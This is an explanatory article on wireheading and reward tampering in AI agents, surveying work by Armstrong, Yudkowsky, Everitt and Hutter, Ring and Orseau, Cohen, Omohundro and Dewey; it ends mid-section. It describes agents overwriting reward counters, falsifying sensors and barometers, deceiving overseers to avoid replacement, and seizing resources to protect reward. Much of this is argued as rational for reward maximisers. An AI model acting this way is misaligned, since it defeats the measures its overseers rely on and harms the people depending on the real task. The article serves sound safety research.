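# Wireheading: Agents That Value Their Measure of Success Instead of What It Measures

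## What wireheading is

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent values or takes control of the signal that measures how well it is doing (the indicator) and neglects the fact about the world that the signal is meant to track (the external property). An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Rats and people can wirehead, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have worried since at least 2001 that machines will too. Many AI systems learn by trying to increase a numerical score, and a system that understands where its score comes from might find it easier to tamper with the scoring equipment than to do the job. Researchers disagree about whether capable systems will do this, partly because they disagree about what exactly wireheading is.

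### Air pressure and barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagined an AI that controls the weather. Its task is to increase air pressure, and it gets a reward for doing so.

Armstrong says the AI is wireheading if it rewrites the counter in its memory that holds the reward, interferes with the wire that feeds the counter, or threatens the people who decide what goes down the wire. He also counts it as a clear case if the AI seizes every barometer in the world and sets them all to read high, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in extra air. The barometers under the domes read accurately, but people can no longer learn much about the atmosphere from them.

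Now suppose the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which raises the pressure everywhere. Presumably nobody who asked for higher pressure wanted this, so the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its makers intended. But Armstrong does not think the AI is wireheading.

The definition Armstrong draws from these cases starts with a goal G, which need not be written down. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure G but stops doing so once the agent interferes. A channel is narrow if the measuring system is much smaller than the thing it measures. A reward counter, a wire, a few human judges and the air inside some domes are all tiny compared with the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide plan acts on the same scale as the goal, so the definition excludes it.

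Armstrong accepts that the size condition leaves a fuzzy boundary. If the domes grow until they merge, they eventually form one dome around the planet with extra air inside, which is simply higher air pressure. Wireheading stops somewhere along the way, but at no particular point. A commenter on the post objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. If that is right, the unclear cases are possible in theory, but few agents would aim for them.

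Video game cases are harder to classify. An AI learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by racing round the course. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because the game is a small world in which the agent was supposed to hit targets. Similar behaviour in SimCity, where the score stands for building, taxes and amenities across a whole city, would look much more like wireheading.

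Whether a behavior counts as wireheading also depends on somebody's purpose. If two AIs compete for a high score in a game and their owners do not care how they get it, the score is the goal, and nothing an AI does to raise it is wireheading. The same behavior would be wireheading if the owners had wanted the AIs to play well.

### The word, and the definition of 2001

The word came to AI from neuroscience by way of science fiction. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would work to receive current through them. In later experiments rats pressed a lever thousands of times an hour, and some passed up food to the point of starvation. Food and sex normally activate the brain's reward circuitry through the senses, but the current stimulated it directly. In Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), people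 wire their own pleasure centres in this way, and Niven called the habit wireheading.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for building benevolent AI, includes wireheading in its glossary, along with three related terms. These terms depend on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal, which Yudkowsky calls a supergoal, for its own sake. It pursues an instrumental goal, or subgoal, only because that goal leads to something else. For example, someone who wants a wet sponge puts a dry sponge in water, and values doing so only because it produces a wet sponge. The wet sponge is probably instrumental too, perhaps to a clean table.

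The glossary defines a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its final goal with the indicator of success. The weather AI would be a wirehead if it valued the number in its counter for its own sake and did not care about the air.

The "wirehead fallacy" is the mistaken belief that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above all else. By listing this as a fallacy, Yudkowsky denied that intelligence inevitably leads to wireheading. On this view, wireheading is a fault in a particular AI, and equally intelligent AIs may not have it.

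The "wirehead problem" is the engineering problem, and Yudkowsky used the name for two different faults. In the first, an internal indicator becomes the final goal in practice, whatever the designers intended. In the second, a self-crediting error, some piece of the goal system "cheats" by assigning value to itself, as had happened some fifteen years earlier in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat. For example, the weather AI might keep a ledger of which of its routines have proved useful, and a cloud-seeding routine might give itself a top mark. The AI as a whole would still aim at air pressure and would not try to manipulate the barometers or its own reward, but it would seed clouds at every opportunity because the ledger overrates that routine.

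Later definitions, including Armstrong's, mostly concern the indicator. The self-crediting error has received much less attention, and an argument that rules out one fault does not necessarily rule out the other.

### Rewards, utilities and two actions

Most later work on the indicator assumes reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A reward function produces this number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward function as typically a computer program on a nearby machine that takes in information about the state of the world and outputs the reward. The paper distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers care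 about. Wireheading becomes possible when the agent can make the observed reward differ from the intended one.

A utility function also produces numbers, which rate how good each possible history or state of the world would be for the agent. The agent applies this function while it plans, whereas a reward comes from outside and the agent can only try to predict it.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes an agent's history as the list of its actions a and observations o, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). A utility function u(h) assigns a number to every history. A reinforcement learner is the special case in which each observation includes a reward and u(h) is the latest reward. Alternatively, a utility function u(s) can score the state of the world, s, regardless of what the agent observes. Two actions with made-up payoffs are enough to show how these agents differ.

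| Action | External property | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 |
| Overwrite | 0 | 1,000 |

An agent whose u(history) is the latest indicator reading compares 10 for working with 1,000 for overwriting the indicator, so it overwrites. An agent whose u(state) is the external property compares 10 for working with 0 for overwriting, so it works. Both expect the overwrite to produce a reading of 1,000 and do nothing for the air. Neither is mistaken about the world, so better information would not lead them to the same choice.

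Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the same contrast into formulas for an agent that is unsure what its actions will do. Let B(s | a) be the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) its probability of then observing reward r. The two agents value an action as follows, each summing over everything that might happen:

- Reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r
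- Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

The utility agent gains nothing by inflating the observed reward r, because r doesn't appear in the second formula. The first formula counts only r. With the numbers in the table, an overwrite that succeeded one time in fifty and otherwise yielded nothing would be worth 20 to the reward agent, still twice as much as working. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with chess, where a utility agent tries to reach a winning position on the board and a sufficiently intelligent reward agent makes its sensors report a win. They also draw a comparison with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which a reward agent would enter and a utility agent would not. The machine gives its user the most pleasant delusions but leaves them of no use to the real world.

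Whether a utility function leads to wireheading depends on what it scores, not simply on whether it is a function of histories or states. A history includes the agent's actions, so a u(history) could in principle give a low score to any history that contains an overwrite. Hibbard's own proposal still starts from the history, which the agent uses to infer a model of the environment. The agent then scores that model. A u(state) could also lead to wireheading, because the chip that holds the reward counter is part of the world and somebody could write a function that scores the number on the chip. Training a system with a reward also does not settle which final goal the system ends up with, and much of the later argument concerns this difference between the training reward and the final goal.

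### Reward hacking and wrong goals about the world

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The circling boat did this without tampering with how its score was calculated. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies the boat's behavior as specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the design of its reward function. It reserves "wireheading" for cases where an agent corrupts its own internal workings.

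*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes both reward hacking and wireheading in one small simulated world. The agent has artificial needs, somewhat like hunger, and earns reward when it relieves them. It can relieve a need repeatedly by dropping a key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming and classes as reward hacking. It can also press a button that resets its needs directly, which Metoyer calls wireheading.

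*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. Ordinary reward hacking calls for a better objective, while preventing wireheading requires a system that cannot get control of its reward signal. One commenter under Armstrong's post doubted that the distinction was worth drawing, since writing a reward function that matches the real goal would fix both. That fix works on the boat, but Majha and colleagues point out that an agent with access to its own parts may corrupt them even when the reward function is perfectly specified.

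Africa and Ting also give a formal test. An action is task-focused if it affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world, and an agent wireheads when it picks some other action to exploit the observations. The test is precise, but it seems to miss the domes, because they change the state of the world and the barometers then measure that state correctly. Armstrong had complained that definitions which fix the measuring channel in advance are correct but miss some cases.

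A system can also learn a wrong goal that has nothing to do with measurement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right. Its goal was wrong, but it concerned the level rather than the score. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes some failures as "caring about the real world in the wrong way", and wireheading and its close relatives as "not caring about the real world".

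Another comment under Armstrong's post lists wrong goals that a weather AI might learn. It might learn to protect the ground from cosmic radiation, which thicker air does, and end up enclosing the Earth in an iron shell. It might also learn to maximise pressure near barometers, or the number on one particular computer chip. The commenter regards wireheading as the special case in which the wrong goal concerns the agent's own workings, but admits that "concerns" is vague. On this view, wireheading of Yudkowsky's kind is one wrong goal among many, which leaves open why it should arise more often than a goal like blocking radiation.

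### Two kinds of reward tampering

Reward tampering means that an agent changes its reward function, or the input to that function, to get a higher reward. Everitt and colleagues classify it by which of the two the agent changes.

Reward function tampering includes changing the program that computes the reward, its output, or the human feedback that trains or updates it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that makes the reward function always return the maximum.

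Input tampering leaves the function intact but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car discovers a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent write its own observations.

Everitt and colleagues model both kinds of tampering in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and should bring only diamonds to a goal area. For function tampering, some tiles switch the reward for each diamond or each rock between −1 and +1. The reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and visiting the user's tile corrects it, so an agent that avoids that tile is also tampering. The best plan for a plain reward maximiser is to set both rewards to +1 and keep working, delivering rocks as well as diamonds. For input tampering, a tile adds a fake diamond to what the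 agent sees, like a small picture stuck to a camera lens. The best plan is then to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

Input tampering is hard to define because not every change an agent makes to its input is a problem. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera picks up, which is acceptable. Holding a photograph in front of the lens is tampering, even though the camera still works. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the relationship between the reading and the features of the world that matter to the task. The agent tampers when it changes that relationship beyond the range of variation the designers intended. By this standard, Armstrong's domes are input tampering.

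Majha and colleagues make finer distinctions and add the agent's beliefs to the list of targets. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for believing the room is tidy could edit the memory address where it stores that belief. Usage of the older word, "wireheading", varies widely. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, while Metoyer applies it to a case that is input tampering in Everitt's terms. Everitt reported in a comment on Armstrong's post having moved away from the word altogether.

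### Wanting the indicator, or using it

Armstrong's definition concerns what an agent does, while Yudkowsky's "wirehead AI" concerns what an agent values, so an agent can meet one definition without meeting the other. A weather AI that cares only about its counter, but has no way to reach it, may go on raising air pressure for years. It is a wirehead AI, but it has not yet wireheaded in Armstrong's sense. Another AI might falsify the barometers because its operators replace systems that get low readings, and its plans require it to stay in service. This AI wireheads in Armstrong's sense because it manipulates a narrow measurement channel, but it is not a wirehead AI because it values the indicator only as a means to other goals.

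Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, study what they call reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They say that their definition does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues approval to protect another objective, such as avoiding modification.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a case in which an AI that wants only a high reward on its current training episode would act differently from a schemer, which seeks reward only to gain influence for some long-term goal. If the first AI found a bug that let it overwrite the number that training actually uses, it would do so, even if its work failed every test and the logged reward was low. It might not care much about getting caught afterwards, since it has no stake in what happens after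 the episode. A schemer would leave the bug alone if using it put its long-term goal at risk.

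## The case that a capable reward maximiser takes control of its reward

If an agent's goal is to maximise the reward it receives, it makes a mistake by carrying on with its job when it could safely set its own reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes this view, and calls reward tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. A simple learner may only associate high reward with the actions people want from it, but a smarter one can work out where the reward comes from.

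In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent that fakes a win has the same rewards as a less intelligent agent that tries to win the game. If that is right, good behaviour from the less intelligent agent is poor evidence that the more intelligent one will behave well.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation. Each of its 20 states paired one of five conditions of the world with one of four settings of the agent's reward sensor: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. Rewards ranged from −3 to +3, and the agent could go to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3.

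Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, gave an agent in a maze a similar temptation. The agent normally earns reward by finding a dispenser hidden on one of the tiles. Another tile changes its sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the sensor-changing tile is within six steps, then goes straight to that tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action earns the same reward. Aslanides calls wireheading rational "almost by definition" for an agent of this kind.

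The setup of both simulations made their results hard to avoid, because both agents choose the largest reward they can foresee and both worlds offer a way to fake the maximum reward. More informative questions are which kinds of goal lead an agent to tamper, and how confident it must be that tampering will work.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) took up both questions in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents are versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. Such an agent starts with every computer program that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen and gives each of the rest a weight. In AIXI itself, the weight halves with every extra bit of program length. For each possible action, the agent uses the remaining programs to predict how much utility would follow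 if it went on choosing well. Then it takes the action with the highest weighted total.

No real computer could finish this calculation. Ring and Orseau still use the model because only an agent with unlimited computation is sure to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of ordinary agents.

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box, and the box runs that program on whatever the world sends back. The first program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. The box stands for any shortcut an agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

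Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents, which differ only in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Every step up to a fixed limit, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached a goal | Every step, but each step of delay halves the value |
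| Prediction-seeking | 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation | Every step up to a fixed limit, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out environments it might be in | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

They argue that the first three agents will use the box and that the knowledge-seeker will not use it consistently. They call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work.

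### How confident the agent must be

The reward-seeking agent can program the delusion box to report a reward of 1 at every step. P(DB) is the agent's probability that its world contains a delusion box, and r̄ is the average reward it would expect to earn in such a world without using the box.

Trying to use the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward per step is therefore at least P(DB), the probability that the box exists.

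Honest work earns r̄ if there is a box and the agent ignores it. If there is no box, assume generously that honest work earns the maximum of 1. Working is then worth at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB). The agent must prefer the box once the lower limit on using it exceeds the upper limit on working:

- P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)
- P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1
- P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, the figure is 91%. The required confidence rises with the reward from honest work, but it stays below 100% unless that reward is already the maximum.

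The agent switches at this point at the latest. For example, if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 whether or not there is a box, the box looks better as soon as the probability that it exists passes 50%.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument needs, so the bound does not cover how the agent comes to think that a box exists. That is a large assumption to make about real systems, since a learner that never finds a way to tamper might never reach a P(DB) near 67%.

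The goal-seeking agent is a more surprising case because it receives no reward. For example, a delivery robot's goal might count as reached when its camera has recorded a particular sequence of five images, ending with a parcel on the right doorstep. Getting those images by delivering the parcel takes ten actions, but the box can produce them in five steps.

Let |o| be the length of the shortest run of observations that satisfies the goal, and l the number of actions the agent needs without the box. Each step of delay halves the value, so using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−|o|), and the honest route is worth at most 2^(−l). The agent uses the box by the time that

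P(DB) > 2^(|o|−l).

For the robot, the threshold is 2^(5−10), or 1/32, so a 4% chance that the box exists is enough. If the honest route took 20 actions, the threshold would fall to 1/32,768. If it took only five, the threshold would be 1, and the robot would have no reason under this argument to use the box.

These thresholds are tiny in large part because the robot is so impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of by half, the same reasoning would give a threshold of about 95% for the ten-action route. The robot would still prefer a box it was sure of, because a faked delivery satisfies its goal as fully as a real one and arrives sooner.

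### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent tries to avoid surprises, and the box can eliminate them. A good predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors before it settles on an environment with prior probability ρ, because each error rules out at least half of the possibilities by weight. Suppose that all environments containing a box have a combined prior of 1/8, while the agent's actual environment has a prior of about one in a million. The agent needs around three errors to conclude that its environment contains a box, and around 20 to learn how that environment works. It therefore finds the box first, programs it to output something predictable, such as endless zeros, and learns nothing more about the world.

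The reward-seeker can forge its reward without blinding itself like this, because it can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and take in information. They argue that if the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeker can come to behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out environments. When it programs the delusion box, it knows what the box will output, so it learns nothing from the output about the world behind the box. It can learn that it lives in some world with a delusion box, but it needs real observations to find out which one. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box, which does not rule out occasional use. Their argument applies only to a version of the agent that already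 knows its true environment, though they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau suggest on this basis that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI. Aslanides later simulated knowledge-seeking agents in a maze with a dispenser that gave reward at random, three times in four. Two designs that sought unpredictable observations, as Ring and Orseau's does, stayed on the dispenser tile once they found it, because nothing else in the maze was still unpredictable. This problem does not arise in Ring and Orseau's environments, which are deterministic programs. Aslanides found that a third design, which valued information about the world rather than surprise itself, explored normally when the others got stuck on noise. Even that agent does not do tasks people set it, so its refusal to deceive itself is of limited help to someone who needs a particular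 task done.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer might try to avoid the problem by having the agent treat the reward as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself. Everitt and Hutter show that the simplest version of this idea fails.

Their chess agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. Losing is worth −1 under the first and +1 under the second, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent gives the first function, which is the true one, a probability of 2/3. By its present beliefs, losing is worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position.

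The agent can also lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. Only the second utility function is compatible with a loss that earns +1, so after the false report the agent would be certain that losing is good. It scores the plan by those later beliefs, which give the plan a value of 1, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent gives every action the same value as a plain reward maximiser would.

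### The display and the camera

In all these arguments, the agent's standard of success is built in from the start. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show how an agent might learn from experience to aim at the indicator in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper in AI Magazine. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

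In one thought experiment, a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and software reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions change this reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. In the first, which Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display. In the second, the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched, so past data cannot show which hypothesis is correct.

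The agent can run an experiment to test whether its reward is the number on the display or the number the camera sees. It puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the display and the camera, and receives the number on the paper as its reward. This rules out the first hypothesis, and the agent has learned, by sound reasoning, that it can raise its reward without improving the world.

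The magic box's display is a perfect measure of what people care about, which rules out the usual explanation that the designers chose a bad measure. But the reward still has to reach the agent through some piece of equipment. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the problem.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

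1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the display hypothesis.
4. Tests that would separate the hypotheses are cheap.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan exists that would give it lasting control of its reward.
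6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people, wherever winning is possible.

From these assumptions, Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity", because the agent would try to use all available resources to protect its reward.

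Whether the experiment is worth running depends on the probability of the camera hypothesis and the number of steps remaining. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agent earns 0.5 per step, gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, and must give up ten steps of reward, a total of 5, to test it. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can earn 1 per step after the test, a gain of 0.5 per step. Over a million steps the expected gain is about 500, so the agent runs the test. Over a thousand steps it is about 0.5, so the agent does not. If the probability were one in a billion, the expected gain would be less than the reward given up, even over a million steps.

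### Replies to the assumptions

Cohen himself offers several cases in which an assumption fails. For an agent that has only ever played simulated chess, the hypothesis that winning brings reward should be much simpler than the hypothesis that reward comes from a record of the game kept by a computer on a planet. The agent would also struggle to test these hypotheses, because it can only move pieces. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a chess program would therefore probably accept the intended hypothesis, that winning brings reward, and never test it. Everitt and Hutter's chess player does tamper, but it has limbs and sensors that it can alter.

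Cohen thinks this protection disappears for agents that do a wide range of work in the real world. Such an agent has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so representing the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

One of Hear This Idea's hosts asked whether designers could teach the agent the difference by holding paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button that marks the resulting reward as false. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward equals the camera's number unless someone is pressing the button. This fits the training data as well as the intended hypothesis does. Enough such examples might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent dismisses it, and Cohen would like people to find out whether that can work.

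A short time horizon also blocks the argument, because an experiment then takes up too much of the period the agent cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its reward for the next hour. But if the agent could stop the clock that measures the hour, it might extend that period indefinitely. The designers would then need to ask how long stopping the clock takes, which could be much less time than seizing power.

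Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it, so it tends to avoid trying anything radically new. Cohen doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent by accident.

Cohen also proposes sealing the agent in an enclosure with the person who gives the rewards, and having it care only about rewards that arrive before that person leaves. If the engineering works, the agent cannot affect the outside world in time to change the rewards it cares about. It might still manipulate the person inside, which Cohen regards as bad but not a disaster.

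Hear This Idea's hosts also wondered whether several agents of similar ability could keep one another in check. Cohen doubted it. If every agent wants to secure its own reward, any of them can propose a plan that secures everyone's, and the others have no obvious reason to refuse.

Alex Turner and others have raised a more basic objection to the assumption about forming hypotheses, which is that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of each game working out what scores points, and the rest scoring them. Cohen doubts that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

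The video game player has to see its score while it plays, but many systems get no such signal once people are using them. Cohen notes that ChatGPT's users have no way of entering rewards, although its developers used rewards in training. An agent that no longer observes its reward cannot run the paper test. Cohen answers that a useful agent will often have to learn what people want while it works, and that any observation it learns from can play the same role as reward. For instance, a personal assistant might take the words "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success, and it could then interfere with what its microphone picks up.

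### Whose utility function is it?

Ring and Orseau's results follow from the utility functions they chose. The reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker all score what arrives through their sensors, so a forged observation counts as much as a real one. Their framework would also allow a utility function that gives zero to any history in which the agent reprogrammed the delusion box, but none of their four agents has one. The results therefore do not show that every sufficiently intelligent agent would use the box.

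They also do not show that a trained system would resemble any of the three agents that do. Ring and Orseau specify each agent's utility function, and the agent maximises it by construction. Nobody writes such a function into a neural network that learns from reward, and the training reward does not determine the network's final goal.

Cohen does not think this difference saves the opposing view. Where some people would say a chess program wants to win, Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning, and told Hear This Idea that the two descriptions mean the same thing. In those terms, an agent that cares about the world and ignores the camera has an enormous bias towards the display hypothesis. Cohen grants that a chess program has such a bias but expects broadly capable agents to lack it. The paper assumes this without measuring it in any trained system.

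High scores would not show, either, whether a video game player wants the score itself or reads it as the best evidence of what the game requires. Both kinds of player could play equally well as long as neither could alter the score. If they could, the second player's choice would depend on how it judged its plans. It would tamper too if, like the agent that threw its chess game, it judged them by what it would believe after seeing the forged score.

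## The case that an agent with goals about the world would refuse

Unlike the chess player that lost on purpose, an agent could judge each plan by the goals it has now. Under this approach, called current-goal evaluation, an agent that forged its score would fail to achieve its goals and not notice the failure. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a well-built AI would reason this way and therefore not want to wirehead. Several researchers have since tried to design such an agent.

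### Three objections from 2001

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought every goal system must contain something like pleasure. They believed the system would come to value whatever code registers that a goal has been reached more than the goal itself.

One reply was that an AI, unlike a person, doesn't need a separate mechanism to notice success, because it can do so through ordinary thought. Suppose an AI gets distracted while crossing a room and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction delayed it and could do so again. It can then strengthen the routines that had suggested watching the floor and weaken those that drew its attention away. Pain prompts similar adjustments in a person, but this AI makes them in order to cross rooms, and has no pain signal to minimise.

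The example shows that a mind could learn from its mistakes without a reward signal. It applies less well to reinforcement learners, which do have a separate signal. Even without a reward signal, an agent could falsify its belief that it has reached its goal, because that belief is still a state of the machine. The cleaning robot does this when it edits its own belief that the room is tidy.

Yudkowsky also argued that the opposing view leads to a regress. Suppose a mind keeps a counter of the goals it has achieved, decides that its real goal is to increase the counter, and consumes whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. If minds always come to value an indicator instead of what it indicates, this mind should come to value its belief about the counter instead of the counter itself. It would then only need to believe that it was storing enormous numbers, and the regress has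 no obvious place to end.

That counts against the view that displacement is inevitable. If the process stops at the counter because the mind values the counter, then a mind that values air pressure could stop at air pressure, and nothing would be displaced. But the regress does not rule out agents that stop at the first indicator. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker stops there because its utility is the reward in its latest observation, and it gains nothing from false beliefs about that reward.

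The remaining objection concerns what the AI thinks its goal system is for. If it regards the system as a means of achieving its goals, it will see a short circuit as a malfunction. Yudkowsky wrote that when such an AI imagines a future in which a breakdown gives it huge amounts of pleasure, its reaction is "Uh oh". It judges that future by how well it fulfils the AI's present final goals, not by how satisfied the future AI would be. The weather AI might consider overwriting its counter a success once it has done so, but it considers this a failure while it is still deciding.

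Most of the later work builds on this argument, which holds only if the AI already has a final goal about the air. If its final goal were the number in the counter, the same check would lead it to overwrite that number.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI he proposed to be open to changing its goals, since its programmers might later find better ones. It would accept a change that came about for legitimate reasons and reject one with an extraneous cause, such as wireheading. His account of self-correction covers how the AI would tell the two apart.

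People sometimes seem to reason this way. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) reported deciding not to take up methamphetamine because Hibbard cares about health and family and predicted that an addict would not. This is one person's introspection, and plenty of people who cared about their health have become addicts. Tomasik (2014) suggested that many agents will avoid faking their reward signals because they are either too dumb to know how or smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. Tomasik called the argument speculative. It leaves out agents that are clever enough to find the trick but do not foresee that it would defeat their goals.

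### The chess robot's register

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used economics to reach a similar conclusion. He predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems from corruption".

The argument starts with how irrational preferences harm the agent that has them. Omohundro (2009) gave an example in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such faults, including ones that no rival has exploited yet. If it removes them all, it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. It also has a reason to guard that function, because a change to it would affect everything the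 system did afterwards. For example, an agent that loves books should not let an arsonist give it the goal of burning them.

The same reasoning applies to measuring equipment. Suppose the weather AI has two methods of changing the air pressure. One raises it by 10 units and the other lowers it by 10, but the AI doesn't know which is which. With working barometers, it can try one briefly and then use the one that raises the pressure, for a gain of about 10. If it has falsified the barometers, it can only guess, and the average gain is 0. An agent that cares about air pressure therefore has a practical reason to keep its barometers accurate.

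Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to maximize the number in the register, part of the program can simply increase that number. Omohundro thinks this problem goes away if the utility function instead concerns what the designers want to happen in the world.

But the argument for protecting a utility function applies to any utility function. A robot that valued the register would have just as much reason to protect the register, including from programmers who wanted to reset it. It is also hard for designers to write a goal about the world when the robot receives only data from its sensors.

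Omohundro listed three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions. An agent might have an unusual utility function that rewards changes to its own stored copy. It might delete parts of a very large function to save storage. Or it might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge hurts its other goals, and show the new function to an opponent as a deterrent, a case Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman. All three arise because the function is stored physically, so it takes up space and others may be able to inspect it.

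### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) distinguishes two ways an agent can use a device that scores outcomes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the difference with a box that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get high output from the box will try to take it over, even if the box is intelligent and punishes the attempt. Another agent might use the box to score the predicted outcome of each plan before acting. A plan to hack the box would then get a low score, because the box scoring it has not yet been hacked.

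Dewey calls this other agent an observation-utility maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant write that a reward-maximising agent works against each safeguard in turn, but that "the problem vanishes" with an observation-utility maximiser.

The wireheading problem disappears only if the agent's utility function gives good scores. Dewey noted that any agent can be described as an observation-utility maximiser, so the description must also cover agents that wirehead. A designer still has to find the right utility function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people want.

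Dewey proposed that the agent should learn it. The agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given everything the agent has done and observed. *Value learners & wireheading* describes how it chooses. For every possible future history h, it considers how likely an action a would make that history, which utility functions U would be probable if the history happened, and how highly those functions would rate it:

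V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

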